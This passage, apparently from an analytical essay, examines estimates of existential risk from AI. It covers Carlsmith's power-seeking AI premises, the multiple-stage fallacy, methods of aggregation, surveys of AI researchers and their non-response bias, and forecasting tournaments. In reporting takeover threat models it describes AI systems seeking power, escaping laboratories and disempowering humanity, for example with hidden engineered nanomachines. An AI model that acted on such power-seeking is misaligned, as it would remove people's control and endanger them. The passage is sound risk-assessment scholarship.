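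Open Philanthropy later funded Good Judgment, a company that organises superforecasters, to put the same premises to a panel of them. The panellists first answered alone, then discussed the questions as a team, and gave their last forecasts in May 2023. In the table, the reviewers' ranges for single premises leave out Soares, who merged several premises, and an anonymous computer scientist whose answers were ambiguous.

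| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Reviewers, lowest to highest | Superforecasters, median, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 10% to 90% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 20% to 90% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 0.1% to 80% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 10% to 95% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 0.5% to 95% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 50% to 98% | 40% |
| Stated total | about 5% | 0.00002% to over 77% | 1% |

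The superforecasters' total is lower than Carlsmith's, even though they were more pessimistic than he was about timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty. Multiplying their first four rows gives about a 10% chance that power-seeking AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, compared with Carlsmith's 14%. But he thought that such a failure would lead to an existential catastrophe 38% of the time, while their medians imply 2%. So they mostly disagree about whether people could recover from a disaster, rather than how likely one is. Quoting the superforecasters' 1% to show that AI is safe leaves out the 10% chance of a disaster that their forecasts also imply.

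The breakdown can also show that people with the same overall estimate disagree about the steps. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both estimated 2%, but Wallace gave 10% to timelines and 95% to high-impact failures, while the engineer gave them 90% and 10%. If somebody built an APS system next year, Wallace ought to become very worried, while the engineer would hardly worry more than before.

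Carlsmith moved only "somewhat" towards the superforecasters. Their written arguments did not persuade him, and he was unsure how much weight to give their record on short-term questions. He was especially unwilling to defer to them on the catastrophe premise, which he regards as largely philosophical. Without that premise, the superforecasters' median estimates imply about a 0.5% chance of disempowerment and his estimates imply 5.4%, so disagreement over the premise explains only a small part of the gap.

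### Whether many steps push the answer down

Yudkowsky thinks estimates like this suffer from what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. He argues that a person can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages, giving each a moderate-sounding probability and multiplying the probabilities. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, thinks even his own 77% is probably too low because he didn't fully correct for this. Carlsmith discusses the same worry and sees three ways it could affect him.

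One is that people find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened. Suppose the world is equally likely to respond well or badly to dangerous AI. If it responds well, there is a 40% chance of a trillion-dollar failure and, after one, a 10% chance of losing control altogether. If it responds badly, the chances are 90% and 70%. On average that makes 65% for the failure and 40% for losing control, the same as Carlsmith's figures, and multiplying them gives 26%. But the true chance of both is 33.5%, because a trillion-dollar failure is itself a sign that the world is responding badly. A forecaster who had taken that in would say 52% for disempowerment instead of 40%. (Carlsmith may have allowed for some of this already, since he writes that things would look dire by then.)

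People may also be reluctant to assign probabilities near 100%. A forecaster who says 90% whenever she is nearly sure of something will arrive at 53% for a claim she divides into six such steps, and 28% if she divides it into twelve. One reader of the reviews pointed out that anybody can think up more conditions, such as the universe not having ended in the meantime through a freak of physics. Adding ten of these at 99% each lowers the final estimate by about a tenth, even though none of them belongs in the calculation.

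Doom could also happen in other ways. A system might escape from a laboratory without being deliberately released, or somebody might build an APS system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. So if Carlsmith's six probabilities are right, their product is a lower bound even for the kind of catastrophe he has in mind. He adds a percentage point or two to cover such cases. Soares thinks they add more than that, including ones nobody has thought of.

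The estimate also depends on whether the argument lists steps to doom or steps to survival. The forecaster Eli Lifland objects in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that Carlsmith treats the task as avoiding a catastrophe, when people need to reach a state in which a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Soares has a similar objection. If survival requires five things to go right and each has a 70% chance given the others, humanity survives 17% of the time and the risk is 83%. Someone who calculates this might instead have found six moderately likely steps to doom and estimated the risk at 5%. The two estimates conflict, but a person who makes only one of them may not notice.

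Some evidence suggests that multiplying lowers people's answers. The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel got 0.4% from his six figures, which surprised him because he would have predicted closer to a couple of percent. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's figures multiply to 44%, but he gave 65% as his overall view. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, but the total they stated was 1%. Some of that last gap may come from multiplying medians, which need not give the median of the individual products. In each case the direct answer is higher, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect, but it isn't necessarily better. A person who goes by her overall feeling about AI could be picturing one vivid story and forgetting how many things must happen for it to come true.

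In the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith accepts that many-stage estimates have problems, but says that leaving a claim whole can hide how many conditions it depends on. Some events do need many things to happen. He also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives roughly 5%. This is weak support for the original estimate, because he was already used to thinking in six steps and chose the new numbers to be consistent with the old ones.

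The objection is probably right about the direction of the bias for most people, but neither side can say how large the bias is, and a person could "correct" for it until she reached whatever number she started with. It seems more useful to estimate the total both ways and, if the results differ, look for the reason. Garfinkel, for instance, could ask which of his six figures he no longer believes after seeing the 0.4%.

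### Distributions in place of single numbers

Carlsmith gives each step a single number, though he is very unsure of most of the numbers. In "Dissolving AI Risk", a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Froolow kept the chain of steps but used a distribution of possible values for each. The model repeatedly picks a value for every step and multiplies the values together. A product is small if one of its factors is small, so most of the results are low and a few are very high. Froolow summarises them with a geometric mean and gets a risk of about 1.6%.

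Accounting for uncertainty doesn't in itself make the risk smaller. If the steps are drawn independently, the ordinary average of all the products equals the product of the steps' averages, so using distributions gives the same result as multiplying single numbers. The low figure comes from the geometric mean, which a few very small values can greatly reduce.

If the distribution describes one person's uncertainty about how dangerous AI is, her probability of doom is its ordinary average, not its geometric mean. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two urns to draw from, one with 200 black balls in a thousand and the other with two. The chance of drawing a black ball is the ordinary average of 20% and 0.2%, or 10.1%. The geometric mean is 2%, and anyone who offered bets on black at those odds would lose money on average.

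The case for the geometric mean is stronger when the numbers come from different people. An ordinary average barely distinguishes a forecaster who says one in a thousand from one who says one in five million, although the second is claiming to know far more. But a geometric mean can give that second forecaster enormous influence. The estimates from Carlsmith's twelve reviewers have an ordinary average of about 17%, while the geometric mean of their odds is equivalent to about 1.3%. Without Thorstad, the figures are 18% and 3.4%. (These treat Soares's "over 77%" as 77% and another reviewer's "under 0.001%" as 0.001%.) The choice of average changes the answer thirteenfold, and leaving out one reviewer raises the geometric mean by a factor of more than two and a half.

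Drawing the figure for each step independently lowers the estimate, because people who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about the others. Nine of the reviewers gave a figure for all six premises. When each reviewer's own figures are multiplied together, the products average 11%. Shuffling the figures among reviewers, so that Kokotajlo's timelines might be combined with Thorstad's alignment difficulty, cuts the average by about half, to 5.6%, even though the figures themselves are the same.

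### Where Soares and Carlsmith part company

The steps are more useful for finding out why two people disagree than for settling on a number. Soares used the three-premise version and gave 85%, 95% and 95%, compared with Carlsmith's 65%, 35% and 20%. Very little of the gap comes from Soares expecting powerful AI sooner, although he says most of his hope for survival lies in its taking longer than he thinks. If APS systems are possible by 2070, a catastrophe is about 90% likely on Soares's figures and 8% likely on Carlsmith's original six.

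This stems from a disagreement about how suddenly AI becomes dangerous. Soares thinks that the main obstacle to wiping out humanity is thinking well enough to do it, and that a clever enough system could design tiny machines that spread unnoticed and kill everyone at once. He thinks getting 90% of the way to a working design wouldn't give an AI 90% of that power, so it could go from manageable to unstoppable with little warning. Carlsmith replied that most technologies improve by degrees. The first aeroplanes flew a few hundred feet, and it took years to build ones that could cross the Atlantic. He was more persuaded by another of Soares's comparisons, that trained software engineers can achieve things in 100,000 hours that six-year-olds cannot achieve in a million.

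People can collect evidence on this. If AI abilities keep arriving gradually, with failures that companies notice and fix, Soares should move towards Carlsmith, and if they jump suddenly, Carlsmith should move towards Soares. The premises show which evidence to look for, which the final estimates of 5% and 77% alone do not. But both men still had to judge how likely a jump is, and an estimate built from six judgements is no better founded than those judgements. Whether such estimates deserve any weight without data or a tested model behind them is a separate question.

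Carlsmith and Garfinkel both gave the incentives premise 80%, but they may have been estimating the probability of different events. When they discussed the reviews, they found that they meant different things by "planning", one of the three properties in the definition of an APS system. Garfinkel had in mind something like AlphaGo with its search procedure switched on, when it tries out possible moves and plays better if given more time. Carlsmith would also count a network that internally runs something like a simulation and acts on the result, even if more time wouldn't improve its performance.

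## Surveys of AI researchers

Carlsmith's dozen reviewers are too few to show what the profession thinks. Surveys reach thousands of researchers but record almost none of their reasoning. Such surveys predate the phrase p(doom). *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes Donald Michie's 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists. About half of those who answered a question about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs called it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

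### The AI Impacts surveys

The most quoted surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, where Katja Grace has led four rounds since 2016 with nearly identical questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the October 2023 round. The team listed everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading venues for AI research, about 21,800 people, and found working email addresses for 18,459. Of these, 2,778 (15%) replied. The invitation was deliberately vague about the subject, and the team offered each respondent $50 or a donation to charity.

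Each respondent got one of three questions, chosen at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the cause they named and in whether they set a deadline.

| Cause and deadline in the question | Answers, 2023 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 | Median and mean, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances", no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 5% and 15.7% |
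| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 10% and 20.5% |
| "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | not asked |

The 14.4% that Grey and Segerie cite is the mean for the version of the question with a deadline. Depending on the wording, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%.

These answers are hard to reconcile. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could ruin humanity, so it can't be more likely than all of them combined. Yet respondents asked about loss of control gave higher probabilities on average. Nobody saw both questions, so no individual gave inconsistent answers, but the gap between the means is about 2.7 standard errors, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. Perhaps the probabilities were higher because naming a mechanism makes the danger easier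 to imagine.

Nearly everyone also answered a question in which they assumed that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divided 100% among five outcomes for humanity. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%, and the mean was 9%. Assuming that the technology arrives should raise the estimate, but this mean was little more than half of the earlier 16.2%.

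The forecasts of dates are even less consistent. Respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, and Grace and her colleagues say they don't know what explains the 69-year gap. They take it as a sign that even the average forecast of a large group may be a poor guide to the answer.

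The team carried out the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the team invited 19,874 people, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the general question, the median doubled to 10% and the mean rose to 18.3%. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where the team finds names. The answers predate the Hugging Face break-in by more than eighteen months.

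### One set of answers, several averages

News reports in January 2024 said researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. That figure was the median of 1,321 answers, and the mean was 16%.

A small example shows how this happens. Suppose five people give 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 23%. Another method is to convert each probability $p$ to odds, $p/(1-p)$, and take the geometric mean:

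$$\left(\frac{0.001}{0.999}\times\frac{0.01}{0.99}\times\frac{0.05}{0.95}\times\frac{0.2}{0.8}\times\frac{0.9}{0.1}\right)^{1/5}\approx 0.065$$

Odds of 0.065 correspond to a probability of about 6%.

If the most worried person went from 90% down to 25%, the median would stay at 5% but the mean would fall to 10%. The geometric mean is more sensitive to very low answers, as when Thorstad's answer pulled down the average for Carlsmith's reviewers, and a single 0% would make it zero whatever the other four people answered. Some researchers do answer 0%, so anyone who uses this method on a survey must first decide what small positive number to replace those answers with.

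The median and the mean both summarize researchers' opinions, but neither measures the risk itself. The median is the answer given by the researcher in the middle, and it would be the same if everyone above the middle were certain of doom. The mean is useful to a reader who has no idea which researcher to believe and treats them all as equally likely to be right. Pessimists affect the mean a great deal, because a few answers of 80% or 90% add more to the total than dozens of answers of 1%.

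The median can also exaggerate a change. People like round numbers, so the median tends to stay at 5% and then jump to 10%. Portfolio reports that when the team pooled the three wordings in 2024, 51% of researchers had given at least 10%. If two in a hundred had written 5% instead, the pooled median would have been below 10%. The mean on the general question rose modestly, from 16.2% to 18.3%, which is probably a better guide to how much opinion shifted. About a quarter of the researchers gave 25% or more.

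### The people who didn't reply

In 2023, 85% of the people the team reached did not take part. Among those who did, 41–51% put the risk at 10% or above. If all the others would have put it below 10%, the share for the whole group would be only about 6–8%. Nobody believes this, but the replies alone can't rule it out. The 41–51% figure may not hold for the whole group if the people who answered differ from those who didn't.

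Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes two researchers who did not take part in the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because many came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, said she generally doesn't reply when strangers email asking her to do more work. She suspected that the survey attracted junior people and people keen to have their voices heard.

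Grace answers such criticism at length in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. About 95% of the people who answered any question in the 2023 survey finished it, so very few can have quit when they reached the questions about extinction. Only 10.3% said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, so AI safety researchers made up roughly 10% of the sample at most. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject also had a median estimate of 5%.

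That last reply is a good answer to the suspicion that worried enthusiasts produced the 5%, but it doesn't address Dietterich, who didn't take part because he disliked the questions. When the team invited non-respondents in 2024 to say why they had declined, only twelve replied, and two of them mentioned objections to what such research might lead to. Grace says this might suggest that around 10% of non-respondents declined for reasons connected with their opinions, though she doubts the share is that high.

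Suppose that 10% of the people who did not reply were objectors who would have answered 0%, and that the rest would have answered like the people who did reply. The objectors would then be 8.5% of everyone invited. Including them would lower the mean on the general question from 16.2% to 14.8%. The median would move to about the 45th percentile of the answers received, which was still 5%, so only a larger boycott would have changed the headline figure.

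Some of the bias is in the opposite direction. People who took their first degree in Asia were less likely than average to reply, and those who replied gave a median estimate of 10%.

Critics have also questioned the funding. Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's former employer, paid for the 2023 survey. Scientific American reports that AI Impacts has also received money from Effective Altruism Funds, and that some researchers suspect this influenced the framing of the questions. Grace replies that funding for this kind of work is easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of what she raised for the survey went to paying respondents to reduce bias. Her team published the questionnaire and registered its analysis in advance, so readers can check both for bias. The funders' interests don't explain why so many researchers answered 10% when asked about extinction, though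 they may well help explain why anyone put the question to thousands of researchers.

### What the question leaves open

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it encouraged "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying how extinction would happen. The complaint is reasonable, but more detail would not necessarily have lowered the estimates, since respondents gave higher ones when asked about loss of control.

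A more serious problem is the phrase "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Grace chose it to include futures that are effectively the end of humanity even if some people are still alive. But she concedes in the FAQ that nobody can tell how much of the 5% is for literal extinction, and that some evidence suggests it is only a small part. Several respondents wrote in comments that they had other outcomes in mind, and the anonymous professor's figures for extinction and disempowerment were 60 percentage points apart. Newspapers that wrote of AI wiping out humanity misreported the result, because the question had not asked about extinction alone.

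Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of the researchers surveyed named existential risk as their greatest worry. Among the examples it lists, malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. More than 4,000 researchers took part, though AI Impacts puts the response rate at 4%.

The 3% is a share of people, while the 5% is a probability. A researcher can think there is a 10% chance of eventual disaster and still worry most about what criminals are doing with AI this year. Grace's respondents were similar in 2023, when 86% thought that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other danger on her list. So answers to the open question show what researchers have on their minds, but they can't show that researchers think extinction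 is improbable.

### Asking people inside the field

In 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI surveyed people who research long-term risks from AI. He wrote to staff at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two academic centres, and 44 people replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, for each of two possible causes. The median answer was 20% for too little technical safety research. For AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended, the median was 30% and the mean was 40%.

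These figures are several times higher than the AI Impacts medians of the following year. Bensinger asked about a broader outcome, but the larger difference is probably in who was surveyed. AI Impacts contacts anyone who has published at a major AI conference, whereas nearly everyone on Bensinger's list had made a career of working on AI risk.

Answers varied by employer even within this small field. The five respondents who said they worked at MIRI averaged 80% on the question about AI systems' behaviour. Excluding them lowers the overall mean from 40% to about 35%.

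A similar survey of 75 safety and strategy researchers in August 2020 found a median estimate of 10% and a mean of 23%. It also counted disasters caused by people misusing AI, so its estimates ought to have been higher than those in Bensinger's survey. Of the respondents who named an employer, only one worked at MIRI. Respondents chose from a list of percentages with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which Bensinger suspected made low answers seem more normal. He accepted that his own job at MIRI might have raised the estimates in his survey.

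Discussing these results, one researcher who had answered the 2020 survey said he was uneasy about giving 65% to things that he expected respected colleagues to put at 10%. He gave his real numbers because he thought the survey was anonymous. But after two conversations with people he expected to put off, he noticed that he had unintentionally told them lower probabilities of powerful AI arriving soon than he normally would. Hinton also kept his estimate of more than 50% mostly to himself. If this is common, researchers' public estimates will be lower than the ones they believe. But it is hard to know how common it is, and a pessimist surrounded by other pessimists might state a higher number than she believes.

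Estimates were still high in February 2026, when 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk answered a survey before a summit on the subject. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%.

The same pattern appeared before most of these organisations worked on AI. In 2012 and 2013 Müller and Bostrom asked four groups to assume that human-level machines would exist and to estimate the chance of an "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" outcome. The mean estimate was 24% among participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence, 18% among participants at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 8% among the hundred most cited AI researchers, and 6% among members of the Greek AI association. The overall mean was 18%, but 72 of the 170 replies came from the general-intelligence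 conferences. Weighting the four groups equally would have given a mean of 14%.

The 8% is close to the 9% that AI Impacts got from a similar question ten years later. The match may be partly coincidence, because the two surveys defined the machines differently, but it suggests that mainstream researchers did not become much more worried about this outcome over the decade.

Audiences at events about AI risk can give even higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of attendees at one such event at Harvard. Before the event, their mean answer to a slightly reworded question from AI Impacts was 50.5%. They had chosen to spend their time on the subject, so the figure mostly reflects who attends such events.

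### Familiarity and concern

Severin Field's 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that the experts least familiar with AI safety concepts were also the least concerned. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) reports that just 21% of surveyed experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for Yudkowsky and Soares's point that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources.

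People who worry about AI like this result because it suggests that the sceptics haven't heard the arguments. That may be true of some of them. But worry can also come first, since someone who is already frightened has more reason to read about the subject and learn its vocabulary. A student may also join a group of friends who talk about AI risk, and learn both the term and the conclusion from them. Sceptics may have read one or two of the arguments, found them weak and stopped reading.

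Even if the arguments do cause the concern, they could still be wrong. People who can explain astrological concepts are more likely than others to believe in astrology, but this isn't evidence that astrology is true.

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, how much people had thought about smarter-than-human machines was fairly weakly related to their estimates of doom. Those who had thought a lot or a great deal about such machines gave a median of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had thought little. Grace and colleagues also report a much larger gap, with 71% of the people who had thought a lot giving more than 10% to an extremely bad outcome, against 34% of the others. The 71% figure can't be right if the median for that outcome was 5% in both groups, as their next table shows, so the 9% and 5% are safer to use. The team warns that people may think about the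 subject because they are worried.

### Asking how bad, and under what policy

These surveys all ask for one probability of one terrible outcome. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to weapons. For each kind, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to late 2030. They did this for a "business as usual" scenario, in which companies and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks, and for one in which they adopt pragmatic safeguards.

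The researchers ran three rounds in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. The panel came from 37 countries and included policy advisers and governance specialists as well as technical researchers, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. It was therefore not a sample of the group that AI Impacts surveys.

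The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. With pragmatic safeguards, the estimates were still above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

"Catastrophe" here covers much smaller harms than the "doom" in p(doom). More than a million deaths would count, but so would more than $100 billion in financial losses, which is a tenth of the damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise and less than Hurricane Katrina caused. The experts could also count civilisation-scale harm to democracy or privacy. The 21.5% therefore can't be compared directly with Hinton's 10–20%, which is an estimate for human extinction.

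The 24 risks can't be added up either. If the 18 largest were independent and each had a 10% chance, there would be an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030. But they are not independent, since an AI-designed plague might count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon. If they overlapped completely, the chance of any catastrophe would equal the largest single risk, 21.5%. The panel gave no overall figure, so its answers could mean that a catastrophe is a serious possibility or that it is close to expected. People who consider 24 dangers one at a time may also overestimate each one.

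Still, the design fixes two faults of a single p(doom). Someone who expects frequent moderate damage gives a different answer from someone who expects probably nothing but possibly disaster. And because each expert considers two scenarios, the answers include an estimate of how much safeguards would help, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares wanted people to ask for instead of a p(doom). Saeri and colleagues caution that the percentages are averages of the experts' beliefs, not measured frequencies. But the deadline is close and the thresholds for deaths and money are definite, so people will be able to check at least some of these forecasts by the end of 2030, if they can agree on which losses AI caused.

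## Forecasting tournaments, expert panels and AI forecasters

AI Impacts offered everyone who took its 2023 survey $50, whatever they answered. A forecasting tournament pays people more for better forecasts, and usually gives them far longer to think. The best-known tournament about human extinction is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Philip Tetlock was one of the organisers.

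### The 2022 tournament

About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in AI or other subjects related to existential risk. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, describes a four-stage process in which participants made their own forecasts, then worked in teams to refine their forecasts and written reasons, and each team summarised its members' arguments.

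No prize can reward somebody for correctly predicting extinction. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, an article on Astral Codex Ten, most of the tournament's prize money instead rewarded arguments that persuaded other participants, correct guesses about what other people would say, and forecasts of smaller events on the way to extinction, such as a limited nuclear exchange.

For these questions, extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The table gives the median forecasts for extinction caused by AI. The last column shows the middle half of the answers for 2100 and comes from *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor.

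| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Middle half, 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% | 0.25% to 12% |
| Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | near 0% to 1% |

The medians differ eightfold, but the groups overlap. A quarter of the AI experts gave 0.25% or less, which is below the superforecasters' median.

The 3% comes from only 29 people, who were probably not typical of AI researchers. People who spend months debating existential risk may well have been worried about it beforehand. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 42% of the experts, across all subjects, had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

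Different expectations about when powerful AI will arrive do not explain most of the disagreement. After the tournament, 78 superforecasters and just over 20 AI experts estimated the risk again, this time assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists by 2070. AGI here meant AI that can cheaply replace human labour or change the world as much as that would. The superforecasters in this smaller group raised their estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was still six times as high as the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

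The participants' written reasons suggest where the rest of the gap comes from. Sceptics thought killing everyone would be extremely hard to organise, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little by hunting them down. Others replied that an AI could use engineered diseases, nuclear weapons or technologies not yet invented, and that it might need to succeed only once. Narayanan and Kapoor looked for quantitative models behind the forecasts and found mostly the same speculation that anyone might offer, including the suggestion that an AI might accidentally wipe people out by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

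The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but less likely to cause extinction (0.074% against 0.38%). Dividing these medians suggests that they thought a nuclear catastrophe would lead to extinction roughly one time in 54, and an AI catastrophe roughly one time in six. Both groups gave AI the largest share when they divided an extra $10,000 among the risks, so a person can think the chance of extinction from AI is well below 1% and still want more money spent on it.

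Four months of discussion barely moved either side, as Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*.

### Rewarding people for predicting one another

For questions about years after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. Those whose predictions were closest to the groups' actual answers scored best. The organisers could calculate the scores as soon as everyone had answered, instead of waiting until 2100.

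Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, explain why this method should reward accuracy using an example of two teams of excellent forecasters, chosen at random. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median answer. Suppose a member of the first team believes that the second team is as able as hers, has the same information and will work just as hard. If she thinks the true probability is 2%, she has no reason to expect the other team's median to differ, so she should predict 2%.

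The argument assumes that both teams are trying to find the truth. If everyone expected everyone else to write 50%, writing 50% would also earn a perfect score. Karger and colleagues therefore want rules that make collusion and lazy guessing impractical. They call reciprocal scoring a "silver-standard" method and advise treating it warily, as an imperfect substitute for checking forecasts against events.

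There is some evidence that reciprocal scoring works on questions with checkable answers. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned some forecasters to this method and others to normal scoring on such questions. The two groups were equally accurate, and both were more accurate than a control group.

Extinction is a harder case because people disagree about it even after reading the same arguments. A participant might think the risk is 10% but know that most of the others will say about 1%. She should give 10% as her own forecast and predict 1% for theirs, and her score will then measure how well she predicts the other participants' answers, not whether she is right about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the tournament's published medians could now make the task too easy. Someone entering a second tournament could start from 3% and 0.38% and adjust them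 slightly.

The people with the best reciprocal scores gave lower estimates. The top fifth of superforecasters had a median of 0.088% for extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts, who were only five people, had a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. If people who are better at predicting others' forecasts are also better at predicting the future, this is a reason to favour the lower estimates.

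Hadshar gives a good reason to be careful about treating superforecasters' higher scores as evidence that their estimates are better. They scored higher than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' answers. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with one another. People also tend to assume that others think as they do, so someone whose estimate is far above the median may guess the median badly, even if her estimate is better.

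Readers can also easily mistake a forecast of other people's answers for the forecaster's own opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, a post about its expert panel, after readers objected that it had misdescribed a question that asked for such a forecast.

### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. In September the institute published its analysis of them, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which chance could easily explain.

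Members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters did not beat a rule that predicted no change, or one that continued the existing trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

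The groups tied overall but not on the AI questions. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to what actually happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
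| Score on QuALITY, questions about long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, the superforecasters more so. The four results are closely related, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have missed all four. Counted as a single result, they favour the experts' view of AI progress by something like 2 or 4 to 1. Multiplying the ratios between the columns would give about 65 to 1, but that would be right only if the results were unrelated.

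Experts also expected faster progress in green technology than superforecasters did, which made them less accurate there. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts' error was larger. Perhaps specialists tend to expect a lot from the technologies they follow, and their forecasts happened to be closer in AI.

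The superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but their own answers suggest that correcting for this would raise their 0.38% estimate by a limited amount. Even when they assumed AGI by 2070, they gave extinction by 2100 only a 1% chance. To reach the experts' 6%, they would also have to change their minds about what AGI would do, and the benchmark results provide little evidence about that.

The institute also found that the correlations between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks, including extinction, were all close to zero. One likely reason is that the participants most and least concerned about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators, according to a passage from the full report that a reader quoted under the tournament announcement. Two people who make the same forecasts for 2024 get the same accuracy score, whichever of them is right about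 2100.

More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters gave it 1%.

### Why ordinary accuracy says little about rare events

Even a long and excellent record might not help much. Narayanan and Kapoor show this with two imaginary forecasters, F and G. Both know the true probability of every event they forecast, and these probabilities are evenly spread between 0 and 100%. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that she never goes below 1%, so she gives a one-in-a-million event a 1% chance.

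F is the better forecaster, but her advantage is tiny. Let $\epsilon=0.01$ be the lowest probability that G will give. On an event with true probability $p$ below $\epsilon$, her expected Brier score is worse than F's by $(\epsilon-p)^2$. On every other event they say the same thing. Averaged over all the events, the gap is

$$\int_0^{\epsilon}(\epsilon-p)^2\,dp=\frac{\epsilon^3}{3}\approx 0.00000033.$$

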